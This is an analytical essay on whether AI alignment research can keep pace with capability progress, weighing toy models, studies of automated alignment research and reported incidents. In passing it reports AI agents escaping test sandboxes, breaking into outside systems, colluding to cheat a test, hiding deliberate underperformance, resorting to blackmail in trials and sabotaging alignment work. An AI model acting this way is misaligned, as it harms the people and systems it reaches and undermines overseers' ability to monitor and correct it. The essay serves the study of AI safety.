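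The incident rate depends almost entirely on how many runs are counted. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The first figure is better evidence of what Claude does when it has an opportunity, because most of the 481 million runs probably offered none. OpenAI has found more incidents after looking further. Engadget lists break-ins at Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum, and more than 50 cases in which agents posted users' images to photo-sharing sites. A jump in known incidents may therefore mean that models are behaving worse, that more of them are running, or that companies are searching harder.

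### Why the two kinds of progress share no unit

Even perfect tests would not be enough to show whether alignment is staying ahead of capabilities. Capability scores measure how much a system can do, and alignment scores measure how often it does the wrong thing. Comparing them requires knowing how much harm each failure does, and that harm grows with the system's capability and with how much people trust it.

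The following numbers are invented:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to AI | 1 million | 10 million |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Failures | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average damage per failure | $100 | $10,000 |
| Total damage | $1 million | $100 million |

The failure rate, the usual measure of alignment, fell tenfold, but total damage rose a hundredfold because people gave AI ten times as many tasks and each failure did a hundred times as much damage. To keep total damage at $1 million, developers would have had to reduce the failure rate a thousandfold, to 0.001%. The tenfold reduction would have been just enough if the damage per failure had stayed at $100.

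A model can be the most aligned so far and also the one whose alignment failures are most dangerous. People give a more capable model more important work and watch it less closely, and it can go wrong in ways they haven't seen before. Anthropic made this point about the first Claude Mythos in April 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*.

If two models misbehave equally often, the one that is better at finding ways into other people's computers is more dangerous. For example, the latest Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, broke out of the test sandbox about equally often. But in a test on 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%, according to Help Net Security. Mythos 5.2 missed about 44% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5.

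Anthropic's risk ratings take account of more than test scores. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, raised the rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the recent incidents had made the company less certain. Three weeks later Opus 5.5 got the best audit scores yet, but the rating stayed at "low".

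For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated its argument that the risk is small, which rests on several claims. The model's better covert abilities weakened some of those claims, but the company decided that its conclusion still held. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the rating, but he worries that a company that reviews only what changed since the last model may dismiss each small change and keep an argument long after it has stopped being credible.

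The race model's safety range was meant to solve the problem of units by expressing alignment as a level of capability. To calculate it from test results, somebody would have to decide how much harm is acceptable, estimate the damage per failure at each level of capability, and work out the highest failure rate that keeps the harm within bounds. They could then check whether an existing model stays within that rate. A pass would show that the safety range reaches at least that model's level of capability, but not how much further it extends, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

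This is also why a gap "in years" between alignment and capabilities means so little. To calculate one, a researcher would need to know when alignment methods will be good enough for a particular system, and no test of today's models provides that date.

### Barak's judgement

Capabilities and alignment have no common unit, so people have to judge which is ahead. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who researches alignment, gave his judgment in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026). The graphs show what he calls "my intuitions". He thinks capabilities are growing exponentially, and that their growth rate may recently have risen as AI began to speed up AI development. He also thinks models are becoming more aligned by several measures, including how well they comply with written specifications, but too slowly for the rising stakes. Dishonesty, reward hacking and vulnerability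 to deliberate attacks remain unsolved, and models are still far from the reliability that high-stakes uses require.

Barak wants ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, closer obedience to people's intentions and better monitoring, including of very large groups of agents. He expects that finding them will take many rounds of experiments, and does not expect a single clever idea to close the gap between capabilities and alignment.

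Some later results are better than Barak's picture suggests. The share of scenarios in which Anthropic's models broke out of the weakened sandbox fell from 39% to about 3% within roughly five months. If alignment kept improving at that rate on every important measure, it might well keep up with the stakes. But this improvement was in one kind of misbehaviour at one company, after incidents had drawn attention to it. OpenAI's experience fits Barak's judgement better. After its agents' break-ins, the company wrote, according to Engadget, that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

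Barak's most hopeful observation was that alignment had kept improving even though models had arguably become too capable for humans to supervise reliably. He linked this to the absence of significant *scheming*, in which a model secretly works against its developers while appearing aligned, or of collusion between models. As long as models don't scheme, developers can use them to monitor one another. He warned that if models began to scheme, their awareness of their own situation would make it hard even to measure their alignment, let alone improve it. The Hugging Face attack four months later showed agents working together without permission, though mostly to cheat on a test. The newest models also suspect more often that they are being tested, and Astra can hide deliberate underperformance when OpenAI tells it to. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence against scheming than it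 was when Barak wrote, though none of this establishes that the models scheme.

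## Whether progress in one depends on progress in the other

Barak, like the race model, treats capabilities and alignment as two trends that can be described separately. In a comment on Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth asks what justifies treating the capability frontier and the safety range this way. He writes that it would make sense if the two were mostly independent, or if most of the things people can do affected only one of them, but he thinks neither is true.

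Wentworth mentions other ways to describe the same situation, such as the average of the two lines and the difference between them. In the worked example, where C starts at 60 and S at 40, the average is 50 and the difference is 20. A discovery that added 10 points to both would raise the average to 60 and leave the difference at 20. He also finds the safety range unclear, because the most capable AI that a company could use safely if it did everything right may be far beyond what it can use safely given how its staff actually work together. He thinks no company of more than about ten people has ever done everything right in a new field.

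Carlsmith agrees that the lines aren't independent, but he still finds it natural to think that risk grows with the frontier and that people's ability to make AI safe has to keep up. He had already listed several of Wentworth's complications and left them out to keep the model simple. He doesn't see how using the average and the difference would be an improvement, but he welcomes specific proposals.

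His reply is enough to defend the model's definition of failure, because S is either above or below C at any moment, however they got there. But the objection counts against predictions about what would happen if people changed the speed of one line, because the other might change too. In the worked example, slowing C from 10 points a year to 8 produced a tie at the threshold of 100 only because S kept gaining 12 points a year.

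Suppose instead that half of those 12 points come from work that needs no new models, and half from studying and using the models that progress in C provides. When C gains *c* points a year, S then gains 6 + 0.6*c*. C reaches the threshold in 40/*c* years, when S stands at

40 + (40/*c*) × (6 + 0.6*c*) = 64 + 240/*c*.

Slowing C to 8 now leaves S at 94, which is 6 points short. The table compares this with the two extremes.

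| Share of alignment progress that depends on capability progress | S at the threshold if C gains 10 a year | S at the threshold if C gains 8 a year | Speed of C that gives a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 100 | 8 |
| Half | 88 | 94 | 6⅔ |
| All | 88 | 88 | None |

If progress in alignment depends entirely on progress in capabilities, the pace of AI development affects only when the outcome arrives. So to know what a slowdown would achieve, people need to know how strongly each kind of progress depends on the other.

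### How each kind of research helps the other

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* is the best-known alignment method that also made AI more useful. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. A model that does what its users ask is easier to sell, and the revenue can pay for larger models. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano discusses whether he regrets inventing the method and whether alignment is necessarily "dual-use", serving capabilities as well as safety.

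OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on staying within its authorisation, so better alignment would have put a more capable product on the market. Methods for supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check also advance capabilities, because they give developers a better signal for training models on those tasks. A test that detects deception probably adds much less to what a model can do.

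Some alignment research also needs capable models. In 2019 Christiano was working at OpenAI on *debate*, a method in which AI systems argue with one another and a person judges which is right. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he said that much of the past year's work had gone into infrastructure, including scaling up language models until researchers could "start to see the phenomena that we're interested in". If a model can't follow an argument, an experiment with it can't show whether debate exposes bad arguments. His team therefore had reason to want better language models for its alignment research.

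Larger models can be easier to understand. Researchers can recognise much of what a larger network learns from photographs, but they can make little sense of what a small one learns from handwritten digits.

### How much safety research needed the best models

A 2026 study posted on the online forum LessWrong measured how often safety research depends on the most capable models. It covered 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, collected from three annual reviews of the field. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 477 of them from 1 to 4, according to how much the main result depended on the best models of its time, and found too little evidence to score the other 44.

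| What the main result needed | All 477 | The 96 most cited |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model, or only models behind the frontier (scores 1 and 2) | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Better models strengthened the result, but weaker ones could also show it (score 3) | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Models at the frontier (score 4) | 2.7% | 7.3% |

A mathematical definition of reward hacking scored 1 because its results came from proofs, without experiments on a model. A test of whether AI agents would resort to blackmail scored 3. Including some of the best models of 2025 made it more relevant, but DeepSeek-R1, which the study counts as behind the frontier, also blackmailed people, in 79% of the main trials. An OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about its safety rules before it answers scored 4 because OpenAI had shown it to work only on o1, its best reasoning model at the time.

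The share of papers that needed frontier models fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the 2025 figure represents five papers and the whole collection contains only 13 such papers.

The differences between subfields are larger. All 43 papers on theory scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 on interpretability. Of the papers on evaluations, 62.5% scored 3. Papers on control and monitoring had the highest share of 4s, at 8.9%, which makes sense because testing a safeguard on a model too weak to get past it doesn't show whether the safeguard works. A halt in capability progress would therefore slow some kinds of safety research much more than others.

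The most cited papers, those with at least 45.8 citations a year, relied more on capable models. The leading AI companies helped write 52% of them, compared with 36% of all papers whose authors' employers were known. Access to better models may have made this research more important, but a famous company's papers also attract more readers, so citations can't separate the two explanations.

The scoring is rough. The author scored ten papers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on five. The other five differed by one level, mostly because GPT-5.6 Sol gave more credit for modest gains from a better model. No disagreement involved a 4, but ten papers are too few to check such a rare score. Even when the author rewrote the instructions to favour higher scores, only 5% of a sample of 100 papers got a 4, which supports the finding that few papers needed the frontier.

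A more serious problem is that research can depend on progress in capabilities without needing the best model. A model behind the frontier in 2025 can do far more than any model from 2019. The share of the research that scored 1 or 2 was 88% before 2023 and 61.3% in 2023, after capable chat models had arrived. If capabilities had stopped in 2019, researchers could not have done some of the later work, even though it scored only 2 or 3.

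The study also leaves out unpublished research inside AI companies, where dependence on frontier models is probably highest. It counts all papers equally, although a single result that requires a near-threshold model could matter more than hundreds that don't. And researchers tend to choose questions they can study with the models they have, so the published record contains little evidence of the research they couldn't do.

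The study is good evidence against the claim that most safety research has to happen at the frontier. It fits the middle row of the first table better than the last row, since theory and interpretability can advance a good deal without new models. It can't show whether people could learn to align systems that could pose an existential risk without first studying systems nearly as capable.

### The ratio argument

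Some researchers whose work advances both capabilities and alignment defend it by arguing that it advances alignment more. The worked example shows that this isn't enough to justify the work, even if every point of alignment is equally valuable.

Suppose a project immediately adds *x* points to S and *y* points to C, and has no effect on how fast they grow afterwards. C now needs (40 − *y*)/10 years to reach the threshold. By then, S stands at

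40 + *x* + 12 × (40 − *y*)/10 = 88 + *x* − 1.2*y*.

The project helps only if *x* is more than 1.2 times *y*. A project that adds 11 points to alignment and 10 to capabilities passes the researchers' test, but leaves S at 87 instead of 88. Each point added to C removes a tenth of a year, in which alignment would have gained 1.2 points. In general, the break-even ratio is the normal speed of alignment divided by the normal speed of capabilities. If alignment gained only 4 points a year, 0.4 points of alignment would make up for one point of capabilities.

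A project that adds 20 points to alignment and 10 to capabilities does well on this test because it raises S at the threshold from 88 to 96. But in practice, nobody can measure *x* and *y* on the same scale, and researchers have an obvious interest in believing that their own work passes the test.

### Soares's toy model

Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, argued in 2022 that even a two-to-one trade usually does more harm than good, because research that people can do in parallel can't replace *serial time*, the calendar time that research needs when each step builds on the last. In his toy model, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join in. Even if different people work on all four at once, the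 whole job takes at least 25 years.

Suppose AGI is 26 years away and the pieces of alignment work that can't be done in parallel take 25 years, which leaves one year to spare. If a project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings AGI two years closer, it has done 90% of the alignment work and shortened the available time by less than 8%. But only 24 years remain for the pieces that take 25, so AGI arrives before anyone can align it.

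By the same arithmetic, a discovery that took three years off each of the four long pieces and two years off the wait for AGI would help, because it would leave two years to spare instead of one. If it shortened only three of the pieces, it would do harm, because the fourth would still take 25 years and AGI would arrive in 24.

Soares thinks real alignment research requires long stretches of work because it needs new concepts. He doubts that anyone could have reached something like general relativity without years of concentrated rethinking. He reads the history of science as showing that a field often builds on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation, trained in those ideas but less attached to them, finds better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of this, even 25 years seems fast to him.

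He has also found that four times as many leading alignment researchers don't finish in a quarter of the time, because each new one tends to pursue a new direction. Assistants and partners might double one researcher's speed, but he has tried and failed to make a programme go much faster by having several leaders work on it.

Research on the behaviour of current models is easier to divide among researchers, since many people can observe models at once. Soares therefore thinks that researchers who advance capabilities to enable more of this research are using up time needed for work that must be done in sequence, to get something alignment doesn't lack. He is more favourable to theoretical research that might help capabilities, partly because it advances the sequential work, provided that researchers avoid publishing results that would bring AGI closer.

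The toy model's result depends heavily on its dates. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm. If AGI were ten years away, a 25-year task would fail even without that loss. Someone who expects AGI that soon and accepts the 25-year estimate has a strong reason to want a halt, as MIRI does, but the model is little help in choosing between research projects.

Uncertainty makes the trade less one-sided. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 50 years. The chance of having at least 25 years is 50%, and losing two years reduces it to 46%. Whether the 900 person-years are worth those four percentage points depends on how likely people were to complete them anyway:

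| Chance of finishing the parallel work in time without the project | Overall chance of success without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47.5% | 46% |
| 92% | 46% | 46% |
| 50% | 25% | 46% |

So the project is harmful only if people were already very likely to finish the parallel work. Soares says serial work is the bottleneck, and his conclusion holds only if it is the bottleneck by a wide margin.

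The toy model also leaves out the serial steps in building AGI. If capabilities depend on a sequence of discoveries that nobody can speed up, a project that adds only parallel capability work won't bring AGI closer or reduce the time available for alignment research.

### Why speed might matter little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013) that slower growth would probably be good news for "friendly AI", his term for AI with safe goals. He expected safety to need mathematical insights that build on one another, while others could build unsafe AI by combining many separate pieces and relying on computing power. Faster growth would supply more researchers and computers, which would help unsafe AI more than friendly AI. He preferred a world where unsafe AI was due in 2055 to one where it was due in 2035.

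In the comments, Christiano objected that this depends on five claims, including that AI will largely determine the long-run future and that safety's main difficulty is its serial depth. He thought none of the five was more than 50% likely and put the chance that all are true below 1%. Even if all five were true, he roughly estimated that 1% more economic productivity in one year would make the future only 0.00002% worse.

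Yudkowsky replied that almost anything, even an event that has already happened, looks improbable if one splits it into enough conditions. He merged two of the claims and dismissed another as irrelevant. The probabilities he gave for the rest multiply to between about 51% and 66%. The two men's estimates therefore differed by a factor of at least 50, mostly because they divided the argument into different numbers of claims and gave those claims very different probabilities.

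Christiano also thought that speeding up everything would be neutral, and that only differences in speed matter. Likewise, in the formula *a*/(*a* + *c*), multiplying both rates by the same number leaves alignment's chances unchanged. He expected growth to speed up most of what people are trying to do, including science and better government, more than it speeds up wars and accidents, and he thought growth was probably good on balance.

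*Economic growth and parallelization of work*, another reply to Yudkowsky, questions whether growth hurts serial work at all. If the population stays the same, growth means each person gets more done in a lifetime. A researcher with better tools can take an idea further before someone new has to start again. If tools let people do 25 years of work in 20, Soares's long pieces of serial work also shrink to 20 years. This works only if the tools speed up the difficult part of research. A self-driving car, for example, gives a researcher more hours to think but doesn't make the thinking faster.

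Christiano has other reasons to worry less about lost years. According to Bergal (2019), he thinks that the number of unsolved safety problems is weak evidence of how hard they are. He also thinks that people who aren't worried about AI now may well become worried as it gets closer to human level. Alignment could then receive much more attention late in the race than early on. Soares grants, for the sake of argument, that the late period may contain many researcher-years, but objects that it will still contain few calendar years.

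Christiano told Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, that faster AI progress might leave society less prepared for advanced AI. But he was highly uncertain about the overall effect, because AI could also help with other existential risks. He thought a funder who cared about safety would probably reduce the risk by entering the field, even if some of the work it paid for sped AI up, because it might make the whole field more concerned with safety. Soares's toy model doesn't account for this kind of influence.

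### The assumption that divides the two sides

People disagree mainly about whether alignment requires a long sequence of work that they can start now and can't speed up later. If it does, each year sooner that AGI arrives leaves one less year for that work. If the decisive work requires more capable models, or if better tools can speed it up, the early years are worth much less.

The LessWrong study supports one part of Soares's assumption by showing that theorists can work without frontier models, but it doesn't show that aligning AGI requires a new theory. The large fall in sandbox violations between Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 is some evidence against his view, because it took roughly five months, far too little time for the conceptual rebuilding he describes. He could fairly answer that this was work on the behaviour of current models, which he expected to be easier to divide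 among researchers. A chain of research lasting several decades is also less plausible if people have to align only a handover system before the threshold.

Carlsmith suggests that a year of safety work could achieve more later in AI development than it would today, if there is a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but still unable to disempower humanity. He isn't sure that this sweet spot exists or that it would last long, and he understands why people distrust a developer that races towards dangerous capabilities and promises to hold back at the last moment.

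Even if the decisive alignment work can begin only late, it matters how capabilities speed up. Suppose alignment researchers need a model at level 80 before they can start. At 10 points a year from 60, C reaches 80 in two years and the threshold in four, which gives them two years to work. A single advance that lifts C to 70 today brings both dates forward by a year, so they still have two years. But if C's speed permanently doubles, they have only one. On the late view, some capability research before level 80 is therefore excusable, but faster progress after that is not, unless alignment research speeds up by at least as much.

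## What happens when AI systems do the research

AI systems already do much of the research at some AI companies, so both alignment and capability research could become much faster. Leo Gao thinks it plausible that AI systems will do most AI research before anyone builds a system that could pose an existential risk, and he worries that both fields will benefit about equally. He argues that if alignment is behind at that point, it will stay behind.

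### Why an equal speed-up preserves the lag

Suppose capability research has 100 units of work left before the threshold and completes 10 a month, while alignment research has 60 units left and completes 4 a month. These numbers are invented, and a unit need not mean the same in both fields, because the race depends only on how long each one takes. AI systems then speed up the research:

| Speed-up of capabilities | Speed-up of alignment | Capabilities finish after | Alignment finishes after |
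|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 months | 15 months |
| 5-fold | 5-fold | 2 months | 3 months |
| 5-fold | 7.5-fold | 2 months | 2 months |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 2 months | 5 months |

When alignment and capabilities research both become five times faster, alignment is one month late instead of five, but still only two-thirds complete when capabilities reach the threshold. Holding capabilities back for a single month would now be enough for alignment to catch up, but people would have two months instead of ten to notice the problem and agree to do so.

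To finish at the same time as capabilities research, alignment research needs a speed-up 1.5 times as large, because at the old speeds it has 15 months of work left and capabilities research has 10. The ratio rises if the speed-up starts later. After six months at the old speeds, alignment has 9 months left and capabilities have 4, so the ratio is 2.25. If capabilities research then sped up fivefold, alignment research would have to speed up more than 11-fold.

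An equal speed-up would also preserve a lead, so the argument is worrying only if alignment is behind when automation arrives. Gao considers two ways alignment could still catch up. Alignment research might gain more from automation than capabilities research does, or companies might move AI labour into alignment.

### Whether alignment gains more from automation

Capability progress seems to come largely from more hardware and larger models, which AI systems can't supply just by thinking. Alignment seems to depend more on ideas. If so, a large supply of AI systems that can do research should help alignment more than capabilities.

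Gao doubts this. He suspects that developers rely on hardware partly because their theories are poor, and that someone with a textbook from the future might be able to build AGI on existing machines. Large-scale computing has beaten carefully tailored engineering partly because the tailoring is expensive, and AI labour would make it cheap.

A study of Anthropic by METR, published in November 2026, supports him. METR estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. It confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown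 calls*. So AI labour can probably speed up capabilities progress a good deal without faster growth in hardware.

In the invented example, if capability progress doubled, alignment would need to speed up threefold to tie. Across METR's interval, it would need to speed up by a factor of about 2 to 4.5. But METR's estimate covers "well specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier tasks may have been slower. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was.

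Another of Gao's reasons for doubt is that, before full automation, AI will mostly make human researchers more productive, and far more people work on capabilities than on alignment. If 1,000 people work on capabilities and 100 on alignment, doubling everyone's output adds the work of 1,000 people to capabilities but only 100 to alignment. This is true, but it doesn't increase the speed-up that alignment needs. The starting speeds of 10 and 4 units a month already reflect the number of people in each field, so a speed-up 1.5 times as large is still enough.

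### Research with a score and research without one

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* asked whether AI models could help alignment researchers as much as they help to build their own successors. Two later experiments, both using Claude Opus 4.8, suggest that this depends on how easily the AI can tell whether its work is good.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes agents that tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel on one kind of misbehaviour at a time. For up to 48 hours, each proposed a training method, used it to train the small model for about half an hour on one AI chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could read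 one another's results but not the test questions, and were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

The leading methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour on tests whose scores the agents had not been trying to improve, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But the check for lost capabilities was loose, since a method could lose around 11 points on a test and still pass. All ten reported methods made the models somewhat worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, so some of the improvement may have come with a loss of usefulness.

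Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the humans.

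This comparison favours the agents because they could learn from every attempt, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores usually includes some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the two results as directly comparable, and they note that researchers at the leading companies might have done better. Still, giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

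An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while a human researcher cost $150 an hour. At those prices, five agents working for 48 hours each cost $960, less than eight hours of one researcher's time. The agent figure leaves out the cost of the chips.

In another part of the study, a weaker model helped align a slightly stronger one, which is closer to what a chain of handovers would require. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it brought that version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the early version had already received some alignment training. The two models were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the result is only weak evidence about larger gaps.

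*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Opus 4.8 on a task that had no score to improve. Agents had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. Each agent had $3,000 for model fees, as well as credits for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

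The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents had given up on their most ambitious ideas after small, inconclusive tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half of their fee budget unspent.

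Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. They had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions. But the reviewers were confident in their judgements, and a repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, so the main problem was poor research judgement.

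The same model was therefore useful when each attempt got a quick score and much less useful when it had to judge its own progress. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the score may not explain the whole gap. If it explains most of the gap, automation will favour the field where success is easier to measure.

That field is probably capabilities. A reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) points out that capabilities ultimately have objective measures, such as revenue, while alignment depends on human judgement, which may be wrong. Capability researchers can also recover from a failure and try again. Chen and colleagues, who share part of this concern, expect some of the harder alignment failures to appear only when agents work for days, so that each test takes much longer than half an hour. But Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody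 knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If much of it does, capability research will meet the same obstacle.

Work that AI can't speed up may limit both alignment and capabilities research. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of *Amdahl's law*, the principle that the steps you can't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can become.

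Suppose AI makes research ten times faster when its results can be scored reliably and leaves all other research unchanged. Capability research becomes five times faster if 89% of it can be scored reliably. Alignment research would become 7.5 times faster only if 96% of it could be. If only 60% could be, alignment research would become 2.2 times faster and would finish after nearly seven months, about five months behind capabilities.

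### Moving AI labour to alignment

Even if automation helps alignment research no more than it helps capabilities research, companies could assign more of their AI systems to alignment. AI systems should be easier to reassign than people, who have specialities and careers.

Anthropic estimates that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. In research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company calls these estimates conservative. Anthropic also cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without using much compute, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. The share of researchers who work on safety could therefore be quite different. The higher figure for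 AI-driven research is a hopeful sign, but one week at one company can't establish a trend.

A fairly small transfer of labour could make a large difference. Take the case in which both fields are five times faster, and suppose alignment gets 12% of the AI labour. If each field's speed is proportional to its labour, raising alignment's share to 17% is enough for a tie, after about 2.1 months. Capabilities lose about 6% of their labour, while alignment gains 42%. If extra agents duplicate much of one another's work, so that speed grows only with the square root of labour, alignment needs a share of between 23% and 24%. (The 12% is Anthropic's figure for compute, but the speeds are invented.)

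Gao doubts that companies will make this change, because he would expect willing companies to be spending much more on alignment already. He thinks the alternative explanation, that they are waiting until AGI is close, has not predicted their behaviour well so far. OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get computing power, by one leader's account, which gives Gao's view some support. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training after the incidents of 2026, which counts somewhat against it. But pausing a training run is different from permanently giving alignment a larger share of the research.

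Competition is another obstacle. Gao expects many companies to automate research at about the same time, so those with most of the automated capacity would all have to prioritize alignment. Any company that does so puts itself at a disadvantage. Better capabilities speed up the next round of capability research, whereas he thinks progress in alignment does less to speed up later alignment research.

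Suppose four equal companies share all their research, and three of them keep alignment at 12% of their AI labour. To raise the overall share to 17%, the fourth would have to raise its own to 32%. Its capability research would shrink by nearly a quarter while its rivals' stayed the same. Gao still considers this problem easier to solve than getting every company to hold back from building dangerous AI, because a single holdout does less damage.

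### How much labour the next step takes

Whether a given share is enough depends on how much research each step requires. Let one step of capability progress take *L* units of labour, and let extending alignment to the same level take *M* units. If alignment receives a share *p* of all research labour, it can keep pace with a steady series of such steps only if

*p* / (1 − *p*) ≥ *M* / *L*.

If alignment gets 12% of research labour, it keeps pace as long as each of its steps takes no more than about one-seventh as much labour as a capabilities step. The total amount of labour doesn't affect this threshold. A million extra AI researchers, divided in the same proportion, would speed up both fields equally and so wouldn't help alignment catch up.

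The labour required for each step may also change from one level to the next. In the following example, each capability step takes twice as much labour as the last, starting at 100 units. Each alignment step takes three times as much as the last, starting at 5. Alignment always gets 12% of the labour.

| Step | Labour spent on capabilities so far | Labour spent on alignment so far | Labour that alignment needs by then |
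|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 14 | 5 |
| 2 | 300 | 41 | 20 |
| 3 | 700 | 95 | 65 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 205 | 200 |
| 5 | 3,100 | 423 | 605 |

Alignment has plenty of labour at first, barely enough at the fourth step and far too little at the fifth. A company that looked only at its first three steps might conclude that 12% was more than enough.

The example would turn out differently if alignment had a once-and-done solution. If the first 200 units of work produced methods that worked at every level, alignment would be finished by the fourth step. The total amount of labour would then matter. If it takes more research to get from roughly human-level AI to a dangerous superintelligence, companies can do more alignment research along the way, even if they give it only a small share of their labour.

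Nobody knows the real values of *L* and *M*, and they may well be linked. For example, if experiments on small models reveal little about large ones, progress in both fields will take more labour. There would then be more time for alignment research, but the research would also take more work.

### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes the same contest as two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI helps developers build even better AI. In the safety loop, people use sufficiently safe AI to improve safety, which lets them safely use more capable AI to improve safety further. The aim is for the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capabilities loop.

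The safety loop includes more than alignment research. Carlsmith suggests that AI could find and repair weaknesses in software, watch for rogue AI systems and help develop defences against biological weapons. It could also forecast the risks of the next model, or help rival developers negotiate agreements and verify that everyone keeps them. Some of this work may be easier to automate than alignment research, so the safety range could grow even if AI turned out to be bad at alignment research. But if people hold capabilities back, the safety loop can use only existing AI.

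Carlsmith's "sweet spot", the zone between AI that can transform safety work and AI that can take over, would be an attractive place to pause. In the earlier example, a handover system is at level 85 and the threshold is at 100. If AI becomes radically useful for safety at 85, the zone is 15 points wide. Capabilities cross it in 18 months at 10 points a year, but in less than four months if research becomes five times faster. Better defences that moved the top of the zone to 110 would extend the faster crossing to six months.

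There may be no stage at which AI can transform safety research but cannot yet take over. People could still use AI for safety work once it was able to take over, but they would depend on its motivations to keep it from disempowering them. Some critics conclude that humans must make radical progress on alignment first. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues (2024), who say that any plan to have AI solve alignment has an "ordering error", because people need aligned AI before they can safely rely on its help.

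Carlsmith replies that giving up on AI labour now would mean losing the most powerful tool available, though also the most dangerous. If AI accelerated capabilities while alignment still depended on human labour, capabilities would probably soon leave the safety range unless people restrained them heavily, which he doubts they will manage. But he takes seriously several ways the safety loop could fail.

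People might be unable to tell good safety research from bad. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could be catastrophic even if no AI tried to sabotage the work. Alignment research includes many vague tasks that people find hard to supervise, so AI could produce a convincing safety assessment that was badly wrong. Developers might then believe that their safety range was at 105 when it was really at 90, and mistakenly release a misaligned system at 100.

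In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith proposes starting with research that people can check through experiments or formal proofs. AI could do a huge amount of this research, which would then help people automate the rest safely. The experiment by Chen and colleagues is an example of such checkable research, and its results are encouraging. It is still unclear whether such results help people judge the kind of work the agents failed at in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

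AI systems that seek power might also sabotage alignment research while doing good work on capabilities. Suppose both fields would otherwise become five times faster, but sabotage ruins 40% of the alignment work. Alignment research then becomes only three times faster and finishes three months after capabilities research. This assumes that people find and discard the bad work. If they don't, they might build on it.

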